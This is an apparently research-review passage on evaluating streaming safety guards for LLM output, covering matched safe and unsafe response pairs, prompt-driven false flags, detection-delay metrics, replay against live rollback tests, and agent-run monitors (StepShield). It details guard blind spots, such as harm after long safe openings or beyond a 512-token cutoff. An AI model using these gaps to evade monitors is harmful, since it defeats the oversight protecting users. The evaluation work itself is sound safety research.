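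StreamGuard's success does not clearly show that forecasting is the better definition. A Qwen3Guard model scored the continuations, so StreamGuard learned part of Qwen's safety policy, on which the test's human marks are also based. The two guards also had different training data. To isolate the effect of the definition, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same responses, one with each kind of label, and test both on responses with long safe openings.

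### Forecasting to withdraw a flag

Wang and colleagues predict the rest of an answer for the opposite purpose, to avoid stopping safe answers. When their system, FreoStream, labels a token unsafe, a model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and labels it safe or unsafe. FreoStream stops the answer only if both labels are unsafe.

In tests with answers from GPT-4o, the base guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B, wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of sensitive but harmless requests, while FreoStream blocked 7.2%. The second check accounts for this improvement, since FreoStream blocked 28.7% without it. Attacks succeeded 17.2% of the time with the base guard and 12.5% with FreoStream.

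Wang and colleagues' main experiments measure successful attacks, wrongful blocks and the total running time of the model and guard together, but they don't include timing on Qwen3GuardTest. Timing is important for this design because the second check can generate up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning while the answer continues. Total running time doesn't show how much unsafe text a user would receive before that check finished.

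## Matched response pairs: early detection or a verdict on the prompt?

A streaming guard can stop harmful answers early by reacting to the user's question rather than the answer. Many streaming guards read both, because "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. If nearly every unsafe answer in a test is unsafe from its first word, a guard that flags every answer to an alarming question can look both accurate and fast. Lenin and colleagues call this the prompt shortcut. Qwen3GuardTest can't expose it, because its 813 responses are all unsafe, most of them from the first sentence.

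HaloGuard 2.0 learned the shortcut from its first training set. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in that set, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. The harmful answers came largely from models with reduced safety training, which tend to comply immediately. At least 45% of the set's 264,059 responses to harmful questions were safe, but these didn't prevent the problem.

Judging a response by its prompt works badly when models answer most risky prompts safely. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested selecting responses for review when their prompts were risky. This caught 77.3% of the harmful responses, but only 12.8% of the selected responses were harmful. It also missed all 32 harmful responses to prompts rated as no risk. A test in which most risky prompts get harmful responses would not reveal this weakness.

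### One question, two answers

Suppose a user of the film website asks who stole the necklace. Two possible answers start by describing the suspects, but the first then names the brother, while the second leaves the viewer to find out. A guard that reads only the question can't distinguish the two answers. Together they form a *matched pair*, and the second answer is the *safe twin* of the first.

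Lenin and colleagues generated 332 such pairs, in which the harm always begins partway through the unsafe response. None of the prompts appear in the training data. The guard handles a pair correctly if it flags only the unsafe response. The table shows results for the base guard, the version before correction. Its last column shows how many pairs would fall in each row if the guard flagged the same number of unsafe responses and the same number of safe ones, but its two verdicts in each pair were independent.

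| Guard fired on | Share of pairs | Pairs | Pairs expected if verdicts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response only (correct) | 13.9% | 46 | 107 |
| Both | 45.8% | 152 | 91 |
| Neither | 40.4% | 134 | 73 |
| Safe twin only | 0% | 0 | 61 |

The guard caught 60% of the unsafe responses and stopped 46% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging at random. It looked considerably better on six public benchmarks, where it caught 69.8% of unsafe responses and stopped 23.0% of safe ones.

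Lenin and colleagues consider the zero in the last row especially revealing because, they argue, a guard that read the responses would sometimes flag only the safe twin. A perfect guard would also score zero, but it would flag no safe twins at all. This guard wrongly flagged 152 of them, and each time it flagged the unsafe twin too. Whatever triggered those false alarms was present in both halves of the pair, and the obvious candidate is the prompt.

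Harmful text in the response sometimes pushed the guard's score over the threshold. If the responses had no effect, both twins would always have received the same verdict. Instead, 46 pairs received different verdicts, and in all of them the guard flagged only the harmful response, which chance can't explain. But something common to both responses determined most of the verdicts. The pair counts alone don't prove that this was the prompt, because twins also share a topic and probably much of their vocabulary.

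The timing of the flags is stronger evidence. On the unsafe responses, the base guard's median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset, a detection delay of minus 40. On the public benchmarks, an intermediate version of the guard made 37.4% of its false flags within the first three tokens of the response. Its score at the first token was 0.59 for safe responses it later flagged and 0.24 for those it didn't. The guard had read only one token of the response at that point, so almost all of that difference must come from the prompt. One could test this directly by replacing each prompt with a harmless one and seeing whether the early flags disappear.

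A detection delay can be negative only if safe text comes before the harm, so responses that are unsafe from the first token cannot show whether a guard fires early. Early firing can also be hidden by averaging, since a guard that fires 40 tokens early on half of the responses and 40 tokens late on the other half has a mean delay of zero. A developer should therefore report the share of triggers that came before the onset of harm separately from the delay of the other triggers.

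### What correction changed

Training the guard on more safe answers about dangerous subjects can reduce false positives, but it can also lower recall. Lenin and colleagues tried a version of this by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.

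They then generated 106,043 corrective responses, pairing every safe response with an unsafe one that has the same prompt and similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe responses open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The pipeline wrote the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the point where the harmful text begins (the onset) is known exactly. In these responses, the 16 tokens on either side of the onset counted three times as much in training as other tokens.

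The released guard is an average of two models, the base guard and a copy trained further on the corrective responses. Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. On WildGuardTest, the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the share of harmful responses missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. This is consistent with the guard relying less on the prompt, because WildGuardTest has many safe answers to harmful-sounding questions. But the corrective data also targeted other mistakes, such as flagging "coke" when it means the drink, so relying less on the prompt may account for only part of the improvement.

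Lenin and colleagues don't report pair accuracy or median delay for the released guard, so there are no "after" figures to compare with the 13.9% and the minus 40. The closest evidence is from an earlier round of correction, for which they report onset recall, a measure of how well the guard catches harm that starts partway through a response.

| Version, earlier round | Onset recall | Average F1 on six benchmarks |
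|---|---|---|
| Equal average of base and corrected models | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrected model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

Averaging raised the benchmark score by 4.7 points but lowered onset recall by 25 points. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging undoes part of what the corrected model learned about reading the response. They suggest that developers who care most about catching harm early might give the corrected model more weight in the average. The released guard may still rely heavily on the prompt, and its benchmark scores can't measure how much.

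The multilingual version of HaloGuard may have the same problem. Its main training set doesn't mark where unsafe content begins, so training treats every unsafe response as unsafe from the first token. Lenin and colleagues report no matched-pair results for it.

### How pairs can mislead

A guard can also separate twins without recognising harm. In an early corrective dataset, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Training on it raised pair accuracy from 13.9% to 88%, but raised average benchmark F1 by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between these gains to writing style, since the guard could learn which model had written a response instead of whether it was harmful. They later required the same model to write both twins.

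A style clue learned in training can raise pair accuracy only if the test pairs also contain it. Lenin and colleagues fixed the 332 test pairs before generating any corrective data, so those pairs may have the same flaw. They also warn that the same pipeline produced the test pairs and the corrective data, which favours guards trained on that data. These problems make a high score on the pairs hard to trust, but they don't explain the base guard's failure, since extra clues would not have made the pairs harder.

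One way to check for such clues is to train a simple classifier to distinguish the safe openings of the unsafe responses from equally long openings of their twins. If it succeeds, the pairs differ in something besides the harm.

Answers from real models are another source of pairs. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open models answer the same 6,000 prompts and used a language model to label the answers. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. The other 491 therefore have both harmful and safe answers. However, different models wrote the harmful and safe answers to each prompt, so style is a problem here too. Sampling one model repeatedly until it gives both kinds of answer would avoid this.

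Mishra and colleagues also trained five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested them with and without the responses. Their measure, AUPRC, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and guessing would score about 0.04 on this data. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the response. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 from the prompt alone and 0.89 with the response. A developer can run this prompt-only baseline on any test set that includes prompts, without onset labels. It may understate how much can be predicted from the prompt, because a classifier trained only on prompts might do better.

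The same experiment shows that classifiers can detect harm early from the response itself. After reading 30% of a response, they reached about 85 to 95% of their full-response AUPRC, and for four of the five, most of the gain came within the first 10%. The first words often show whether a model is refusing ("I can't help") or complying ("Sure! Here is"). A guard that uses these words is judging the response rather than only the prompt, but they are less useful when the harm follows a long harmless opening, as in many of the HaloGuard pairs.

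### Triggers and human-marked onsets

Fang and colleagues found, without using matched pairs, that Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tend to fire too early. For each of their 300 responses with human-marked onsets, they recorded where a guard first fired as a fraction of the response's length. They compared the distribution of these positions with that of the onsets. The triggers of their own guard, NExT-Guard, followed the onsets closely. NExT-Guard adds up internal features of a language model that tend to be more active on unsafe text, and needs no token labels.

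Comparing the two spreads can hide errors on individual responses. Suppose the harm begins at 10% in one response and 50% in another, and a guard fires at 50% in the first and 10% in the second. The spreads match, but the first trigger is much too late and the second much too early. Subtracting the onset from the trigger in each response would show both errors.

These responses have no matched safe responses, so we can't tell from the comparison why the two guards flagged them early. The prompt isn't the whole explanation, because in some of Fang and colleagues' examples Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged too soon even when it received only the response. This fits their view that it reacts to keywords.

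A guard that times its flags well on unsafe responses may also flag many safe ones. *PGuard* ran all three guards on safe responses from two tests of needless blocking. NExT-Guard, which had the best timing in Fang and colleagues' comparison, flagged 44.1% of them on average, compared with 6.2% for SCM and 0.45% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The result may be unfair to NExT-Guard, because *PGuard* had no official threshold for it and set its own.

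The figure for Qwen3Guard-Stream also varies with the test set. Wang and colleagues measured an average wrongful blocking rate of 11.4% for the same size of guard on four other sets of harmless requests. False positives depend so much on the test set that they should be measured on the same questions as detection time, which matched pairs make possible.

### An early flag with no onset to compare

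*PGuard* reports that it flagged 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected within the first 10% of their tokens, and 92.3% within the first 20%. These figures exclude the responses it missed. They also don't show whether the flags were early relative to the harm, because the analysis doesn't use onsets.

The prompt could influence these early flags. PGuard uses the generating model's activations, which reflect the prompt as well as the response. One version also starts its running assessment of the response from a summary of the prompt, so its score at the first response token could depend mostly on the prompt.

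To interpret the 86.3%, we would first need to know the onset of every detected response, the point where it turns unsafe. If 86.3% of them turned unsafe within the first 10%, a guard that always fired exactly at the onset would produce the same figure. If only 60% did, PGuard must have flagged at least 26.3% of the detected responses before their onset. PGuard's developers could calculate this for part of their data, because two of their eight response test sets, FineHarm and the Qwen3Guard test set, have labels that locate harm. They would also need to know how often PGuard flags safe answers to the same questions.

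There is some evidence that PGuard doesn't just carry its verdict on the question over to the answer. On XSTest's harmless questions, the version that starts from a summary of the question, running on Qwen3-8B, flagged 17.8% of the questions but only 1.7% of the answers. This isn't conclusive because PGuard uses different thresholds for questions and answers. These questions also only sound harmful, so safe answers to harmful questions would be a harder test.

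The developers also checked whether flags persist. In the versions that average over earlier tokens, more than 95% of flagged responses scored above 0.5 for at least 20 consecutive tokens. That suggests steady predictions, but a guard that scored only the question would also be steady, because the question doesn't change.

False alarms can also look like early detection in monitors of AI agents. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 108 coding-agent runs that turn harmful at a marked step and 108 matched runs that stay clean. Alerts before the marked step earn no credit for timeliness. A monitor with 847 text-matching rules caught 86.1% of the harmful runs, but it fired five steps too early on average and also flagged 77.8% of the clean runs. Only 23% of its detections came at the marked step or within the next three, compared with 24% for a monitor that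 flags every run at a random step. For a language model used as a monitor, 89% of detections fell in that window, and it flagged 5.6% of the clean runs.

### Could an early flag be a good forecast?

A developer might reply that a guard should fire before the onset, and some guards are built to do so. The model card for *ProbGuard 0.6b* describes a guard that uses the generating model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens to estimate how likely the final response is to become unsafe. StreamGuard also learns to forecast, and for guards like these a negative delay may be a success.

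Safe twins help to separate a useful forecast from a verdict on the prompt:

| First flag on the unsafe response | Safe twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the onset | Not flagged | A useful forecast, or a clue in the writing style |
| Before the onset | Flagged | A verdict on the prompt or on something else the twins share |
| At or after the onset | Not flagged | Recognition of harmful text |
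| At or after the onset | Flagged | Oversensitivity to the topic |

The forecasting defence doesn't work well for HaloGuard's base guard. The guard flagged 198 of the unsafe responses, and in 152 of those pairs (77%) it also flagged the safe twin. If these flags were forecasts, the guard usually made the same forecast for an answer that stayed safe.

However, matched pairs can unfairly penalize a guard that predicts harm before it appears. If both responses begin with exactly the same words, any guard that fires during that opening will flag both and fail the pair. Stopping there might still be sensible if nine out of ten continuations would be harmful, but a matched pair always has one harmful and one safe ending, however rare the safe one would be in use.

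The same point counts against guards that judge the prompt. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 53% of the prompts carry a malicious label, but only 3.7% of the responses are harmful. Even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, fewer than 7% of the answers to such prompts would be harmful, so a guard that stopped every answer to a malicious prompt would be wrong more than 93% of the time. The share will differ with other prompts and models, because many of these prompts try to override a model's instructions rather than ask for something dangerous, and a less cautious model would give more harmful answers.

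A more direct way to test a forecast is to apply StreamGuard's labelling method to the prefix at which the guard fired, using the product's own model to write the continuations. These show how likely a safe ending is, while a safe twin shows only that one is possible.

Looking ahead can also remove mistaken flags while letting few additional attacks succeed. In Wang and colleagues' FreoStream, the second check sharply reduced wrongful blocking and raised the share of successful attacks only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

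## Replaying stored responses or testing on live output: StreamGuardBench

Models differ in how often they give harmful answers to risky prompts, so a guard's test results may also depend on which model's answers it reads. *Kelp*, an October 2025 paper from the Alibaba group that built PGuard, raises this objection to earlier tests of guards that read a model's activations. It argues that those tests used stored answers from older models or toxic text written by people. The protected model wrote none of this text and only processed it to give the guard activations to read, so such a test can't show how much harmful content the guard would remove from the model's own output.

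### One benchmark, ten models

StreamGuardBench instead consists of each protected model's own answers. Five text models answered prompts from the safety datasets WildGuard and S-Eval, and five models that also accept images answered prompts from MMSafetyBench and FigStep. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is in both groups, so there are nine models in total. Each text model answered 49,659 prompts and each image model 4,000, which makes about 268,000 labelled pairs of prompt and answer. The models always generated the most likely next token, so the answers are reproducible.

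The language model Kimi-K2 labelled most of the answers as harmful or harmless, while S-Eval's creators provided the labels for the S-Eval answers. On WildGuard's original test answers, Kimi-K2's labels matched the existing ones 97% of the time, compared with 91% for WildGuard's own classifier. For image prompts, software extracted the text from the picture and passed it to Kimi-K2. The resulting labels matched those of human raters more often than labels from a judge given the image directly.

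A 3% error rate matters when unsafe answers are rare. Of Qwen3-8B's 1,725 test answers to the WildGuard prompts, 284 are unsafe. If 3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect guard would get an F1 of only about 91.

### Response F1 and Streaming F1

Kelp's developers score each guard twice. *Response F1* uses the guard's prediction at the last token of the answer. *Streaming F1* uses the first-flag rule, which counts an answer as unsafe if the guard flags any token. Streaming therefore flags every answer that is flagged at the last token, and may flag others.

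The table gives both scores on Qwen3-8B's answers. Kelp is an add-on with 20 million parameters that keeps a memory of risk from token to token. RoBERTa is a small text classifier, and DSA:PLR is an earlier guard that reads activations. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe answers.

| Guard | WildGuard, Response F1 | WildGuard, Streaming F1 | S-Eval, Response F1 | S-Eval, Streaming F1 |
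|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 84.6 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Kelp, trained only on the last token | 84.3 | 50.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| RoBERTa | 79.6 | 76.6 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| DSA:PLR | 24.1 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 78.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.1 | 56.0 | 25.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the benchmark | 82.9 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 79.3 |
| Flags every answer | 28.3 | 28.3 | 69.5 | 69.5 |

The first two rows show why the second score is necessary. On WildGuard, the two versions of Kelp have almost the same Response F1, but the one trained only on the last token loses 33 points in streaming. The full training method also penalises high scores at the start and scores that fluctuate.

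Kelp's F1 on WildGuard was only 1.3 points lower in streaming, where any token could trigger the guard, than when it judged at the last token, but many verdicts changed. In another test, the developers replaced every flagged answer with a fixed refusal. This cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 3.1% with last-token judging and to 2.0% with streaming. Combined with the F1 scores, these rates imply that streaming caught 250 of the 284 unsafe answers instead of 231, but more than doubled false positives, from 31 to 66 of the 1,441 safe answers.

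The headline result is that Kelp's average Streaming F1 is 15.61 points above that of the previous best, DSA:PLR, which was not designed for streaming. On both image datasets, DSA:PLR scores the same as a guard that flags everything. RoBERTa, which reads only text, averages just 4.1 points less than Kelp. Llama Guard 3 improved greatly after training on the benchmark and beat Kelp on WildGuard, though not on S-Eval. It had fewer chances to raise a false flag because it checked every ten tokens, while Kelp checked every token.

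### When another model wrote the text

Kelp's developers also tested whether a guard must be trained on answers from the model it protects. They kept the guard attached to one model and trained it on answers from other models. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B worked notably worse, especially for Streaming F1, and mixing answers from all the other models narrowed the gap. The developers suspect the cause is differences in how models split text into tokens and phrase refusals. The experiment supports their objection only indirectly, because it changed the training text and not the test text.

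Wei, Yang and colleagues make a closer comparison in *ADTGuard* (October 2026). Their guard also reads activations, and it chooses which four of the model's layers to read at each token. They tested it on WildGuard's original answers and on Qwen3-8B's answers to the same prompts. Each set has 284 unsafe answers out of about 1,700, so the share of unsafe answers can't explain a difference in F1 between the sets.

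| Guard | Streaming F1, original answers | Streaming F1, Qwen3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| ADTGuard | 73.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| SentGuard 4B | 75.6 | 74.9 |

ADTGuard ranks last on the original answers and first on Qwen3-8B's. Who wrote the answers may not be the only reason, since people labelled the original answers and Kimi-K2 labelled the new ones, and the two rival guards checked the new answers only every ten tokens. Still, a developer choosing a guard for Qwen3-8B would have picked a different one depending on which set of results they used.

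The model that supplies the activations seems to matter less. Wei and colleagues attached ADTGuard to Llama and Gemma models and ran Qwen3-8B's answers through them, and it still scored 83.6 and 82.5. The Qwen version also took its activations from the base model, although the chat model had written the answers. So none of their main tests used activations from the exact model that wrote the text.

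Results for the same guard also vary between papers. Kelp scored 60.1 on the WildGuard prompts in Wei and colleagues' run and 83.3 in its developers' run, perhaps partly because Wei and colleagues used the base model. ADTGuard leads Kelp by 25.8 points based on the first score and 2.5 based on the second.

### Is the SIREN comparison fair?

Wei and colleagues used both of Kelp's scores to evaluate SIREN, a guard that Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained on complete texts. SIREN averages the model's activations over all tokens and uses the most informative of those averages to classify the text. To test SIREN on streaming text, Wei and colleagues recalculated the averages after every response token and flagged the answer if SIREN's score ever exceeded 0.5.

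They describe this adapter as their own addition, but Jiao and colleagues had already run a streaming test with a similar running average. On reasoning text from Qwen3GuardTest, SIREN caught more unsafe examples than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every position tested. All the examples were unsafe, so the test could not measure false alarms.

SIREN did much worse once the test included safe answers. On Qwen3-8B's answers to the WildGuard prompts, a version trained on that benchmark scored 78.9 on Response F1 and 55.9 on Streaming F1. The drop comes from false positives, and the two scores imply that SIREN stopped between 13% and 31% of the safe answers.

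This is a fair test of Jiao and colleagues' claim that SIREN works in streaming without further training, but a less fair comparison of the two designs, because ADTGuard was trained with a separate target for each token. When Wei and colleagues instead trained ADTGuard with the whole answer's label on every token, it wrongly flagged 137 of 467 safe S-Eval answers, compared with 38 for the normal version. SIREN's poor result may therefore reflect its training more than the features it uses.

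The adapter has two other weaknesses. Its running average includes the prompt, so five tokens into the answer to a 60-token question, the question still makes up 92% of the average. An alarming question could therefore trigger a flag almost by itself. The adapter also truncates the prompt and answer to a combined 512 tokens. Answers can run to 2,048 tokens, so SIREN can't detect harm that begins after the cutoff.

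A fairer comparison would match the two guards' false positive rates. Jiao and colleagues also suggest a more permissive threshold early in the text, which might remove many of the false flags. SIREN doesn't always fail with the adapter. When attached to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 91.1 and 90.6 on S-Eval, which is almost no drop.

### From replay to live generation

Wei and colleagues caution that Streaming F1 "does not reflect how early the intervention occurs". In one of their examples, a user asked for euphemisms to ridicule someone's weight. Streaming F1 would count the result as a complete success, even though ADTGuard stopped the answer at token 105 of 236, after four taunts had reached the user.

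In that example the guard actually stopped the model, and the text before the stop was identical to the text from an earlier run without intervention. When a model always picks its most likely token and the guard only reads the output, replaying the model's own answer predicts exactly what a user would see before the stop. But the stored answer continues past the stop, so replay can't show what the product would do next.

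StreamGuardBench is still a replay test in this sense, because the guard could not interrupt the models while they were generating the benchmark's answers. *PlugGuard*, the paper's later conference version, nevertheless describes those answers as "on-the-fly".

| Test | Example | Main strength | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of text by other models or people | FineHarm | Testers can choose or build the cases they need | Errors on the protected model's own text |
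| Replay of the protected model's own text | StreamGuardBench | The model's own style and mix of harm | Anything after a stop |
| Live generation that the guard can stop | Qwen3Guard's rollback experiment | Retries, waiting time and the final answer | How several guards judge identical complete answers |

Constructed text remains useful because testers can choose combinations of questions and answers that a live model might rarely produce. *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark built from such deliberate combinations. Some cases pair a harmful question with a safe refusal, and others continue a safe opening safely, to check that the guard stays silent.

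### What happens after the stop

The Qwen Team ran a live test in which a stop led to a new attempt. They combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with the method from *CARE* (2025), which rolls back unsafe text and has the model write a critique of its own output to guide the next attempt. The system used a buffer of 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

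| Measure | Direct answers, no guard | Direct answers, with rollback | Answers with reasoning, no guard | Answers with reasoning, with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| Safety rate, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 95.7% | 59.0% | 88.9% |
| Quality score | 50.0 | 66.4 | 58.1 | 67.8 |
| Average added wait | – | 70.1 tokens | – | 101.0 tokens |

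Replay could not have produced the rollback figures, because the stored answers don't contain the rewritten text. It could show that the guard fired, but not whether the next attempt was safe or useful, or how long the user waited for it.

The share of direct answers rated unsafe after rollback depended on the judge, at 14.3% with Qwen3-235B and 4.3% with WildGuard. A Qwen3-235B model also helped label the guard's training data, so WildGuard is the more independent judge, and its ratings also showed a large improvement. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so the average wait would probably be shorter in ordinary use.

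The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the guard from that of the self-critique. Two more runs would help, one that replaced each flagged answer with a refusal and one that retried without the critique. The Qwen Team also doesn't report how often the guard interrupted harmless answers, or whether rollback made those answers worse.

Retrying after a flag can also let through more unsafe answers than stopping. Suppose a model writes an unsafe answer half the time, and its guard misses one unsafe answer in ten and never flags a safe one. If the product stops at a flag, 5% of requests end in an unsafe answer. If it retries until an answer passes, and each attempt is independent, the share rises to about 9%, because each retry can produce another unsafe answer that the guard misses. CARE's critique is meant to make each new attempt more likely to be safe.

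The same problem occurs in video. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures exposure by the number of harmful frames that reach the viewer. Its guard let through 2.53 frames excluding retries and 8.28 including them.

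## Summarising delay and misses: SentGuard's measures and early-risk scores

A streaming test records a trigger position for each unsafe answer the guard catches and nothing for those it misses. To compare guards, a developer has to summarise these positions and misses in a few numbers. *SentGuard*, published in June 2026, uses three measures for this.

### Sentences that end at commas

Each time the model finishes a sentence, SentGuard reads the user's question and the answer so far. A short buffer holds back the new sentence while the guard checks it and the model writes the next one. If the guard flags the answer at the third sentence, the user has seen only the first two.

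These "sentences" are often shorter than real ones because the splitting program cuts at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, even inside decimals and web addresses. "Well, since you ask, the thief is her brother." counts as three sentences. In the developers' timing test, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 "sentences", so two of them come to about 20 tokens.

The splitter also drops any closing text that doesn't end in punctuation. The developers use the same splitting method in their tests, so the guard may never receive a harmful last line that lacks end punctuation. Streaming could then miss a response that the full-text verdict flags.

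Let f be the number of the sentence at which the guard first flags an unsafe response, with f = ∞ if it never does. The three measures are:

Detection@K = (unsafe responses with f ≤ K) / (all unsafe responses)

Mean first detection sentence (MFDS) = (sum of f over detected unsafe responses) / (number of detected unsafe responses)

Streaming false positive rate (SFPR) = (safe responses flagged at any sentence) / (all safe responses)

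Across five test sets, SentGuard detected an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with a mean MFDS of 1.72 and a mean SFPR of 7.41%. These averages weight each test set equally, so the 78 unsafe responses in XSTest count as much as the 517 in StreamSafe, the developers' own set. The false positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

All three measures count from the start of the response, although StreamSafe's annotations mark the sentence where the harm begins. As on Qwen3GuardTest, a guard that flagged everything would therefore look perfectly timed, and the problem would show up only in the SFPR. On Safe-RLHF, GPT-5.5 had an apparently excellent MFDS of 1.34 but stopped 29.3% of the safe responses.

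The same problem affects the developers' test of their training method. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete answers caught 53.9% of unsafe responses at the first sentence, and a version also trained on prefixes caught 83.5%. The developers cite the continued gains at later sentences as evidence that prefix training did more than shift the threshold, but a lower threshold would also raise detection at every sentence. The paper doesn't report the first version's false positive rate, which would help to settle this.

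### How missed responses enter the mean

By the published formula, missed responses drop out of the MFDS. The published results suggest otherwise.

Detection@1, 2, 4 and 6 show roughly when each guard caught the responses it detected within six sentences. If the mean covers all unsafe responses, we can also estimate the average position assigned to the rest. The last column gives this estimate for four guards on BeaverTails.

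| Guard | Caught within 6 sentences | Published MFDS | Implied average for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 93.2% | 1.98 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 2.24 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.4% | 2.48 | 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.7% | 3.71 | 10.1 |

The estimate is close to 10 for all eight guards in the comparison, although the uncaught share ranges from 7% to 21%. The mean probably includes missed responses, each recorded as detected at its last sentence. BeaverTails answers are short, so an average length of about 10 sentences is plausible. If the mean left out misses, the similar estimates would be a strange coincidence unless every guard eventually caught every unsafe response. That is hard to believe of Llama Guard 3, whose full-text F1 on the set was 67.7.

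In that case misses raise the published means, but by an amount that depends on the length of the answer. On WildGuardTest, where answers are long, Gemini-3.5-Flash has an MFDS of 18.22. Most of that comes from the 52% of unsafe responses it had not caught by the sixth sentence. The paper gives no final miss rate, so readers can't tell how many of these it caught later.

### Why sentences don't convert to tokens

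The developers also measured how much of each unsafe response SentGuard read before its first flag, and how many fewer tokens the model would generate if it stopped there.

| Test set | MFDS | Share of tokens read | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1.98 | 26.7% | 64 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.08 | 18.7% | 90 |
| XSTest | 1.29 | 7.2% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 2.58 | 4.7% | 451 |
| StreamSafe | 1.68 | 9.0% | 164 |

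SentGuard needed the most sentences on WildGuardTest but read the smallest share of the text there. The answers in that set average about 470 tokens, compared with 87 in BeaverTails. The length of a "sentence" also varies, from roughly 9 tokens on WildGuardTest to 19 on Safe-RLHF, if the tokens read are divided by the MFDS. No single rate could therefore convert one measure into the other. A developer who saves the character position of every trigger can calculate all of these measures.

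Like TTD, the number of tokens saved depends on how much text would have followed the trigger. A missed response saves none, and the paper doesn't say whether the averages include misses.

### A mean that rewards missing

Suppose guard A catches half of the unsafe responses after 10% of their text and misses the rest. Guard B catches the same half at 10% and the other half at 50%. B is never slower than A and catches twice as many responses. But when the mean delay is taken over detected cases only, it is 10% for A and 30% for B, so A looks three times as fast. KT's average TTD has the same flaw.

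Counting each miss as 100% reverses the ranking, with A at 55% and B at 30%. This treats a miss the same as a flag on the last word. That is fair if the user reads the text as it arrives, because the user has read everything either way. It is less fair if the product deletes flagged answers or sends them to a human reviewer, because a late flag is then still useful.

A *detection curve* avoids the choice. It plots D(x), the share of all unsafe responses that the guard has caught by point x. A's curve rises to 50% at x = 10% and stays there. B's also rises to 50% at that point, then to 100% halfway through the text. The mean with misses counted as 100% is the area above the curve:

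A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55

B: 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30

SentGuard's Detection@K figures are points on such a curve, with sentences on the horizontal axis. They show differences that would not be visible in a mean. On BeaverTails, WildGuard had caught more after one sentence (77.9% against SentGuard's 76.3%), but SentGuard was ahead after two (83.5% against 82.5%). A second curve should show the share of safe responses stopped up to each point. WildGuard's would end at 23.8% and SentGuard's at 7.9%.

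Misses are like *censored* observations in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the survival time is longer than the study. Leaving such patients out would make survival look shorter than it is, just as leaving out misses makes a guard look faster.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, can mislead here. Suppose that five of ten unsafe responses end after two sentences without a flag, and the guard flags the other five at the third sentence. Kaplan–Meier removes the finished responses from the count before the third sentence. The guard flags all the rest, so the estimated detection rate is 100%. In effect, the method assumes that the guard would have caught the short responses if they had continued, but they ended unflagged and the user has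 read them. The correct figure is 50%, which a detection curve gives when it divides by all the unsafe responses. If the horizontal axis is the share of text read, every miss is censored at 100% and the two methods agree.

### ERDE and latency-weighted F1

Researchers who look for signs of depression in people's posts have faced the same problem for a decade. In eRisk, a yearly competition that began in 2017, a system receives the posts of many Reddit users in order and can raise an alert about a user at any point. The alert is final, as it is under a guard's first-flag rule.

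One of its scores is the early risk detection error (ERDE), proposed in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (Losada and Crestani, 2016). ERDE assigns each user a cost and averages the costs over all users, so lower is better.

| Outcome for a user | Cost |
|---|---|
| At risk, alert after k posts | lc(k) × c_tp |
| At risk, no alert | c_fn |
| Not at risk, alert | c_fp |
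| Not at risk, no alert | 0 |

The cost of delay is an S-shaped curve:

lc(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

The parameter o sets where the curve climbs. With o = 5, the penalty is 0.05 after two posts, 0.5 after five and 0.95 after eight. Losada and Crestani suggest setting c_fn to 1 and c_fp to the share of users at risk. Where late detection has severe consequences, they set c_tp equal to c_fn, so that a very late alert is penalised as heavily as a miss. In the 2017 competition, 52 of 401 test users were depressed, which made c_fp 0.129, according to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019).

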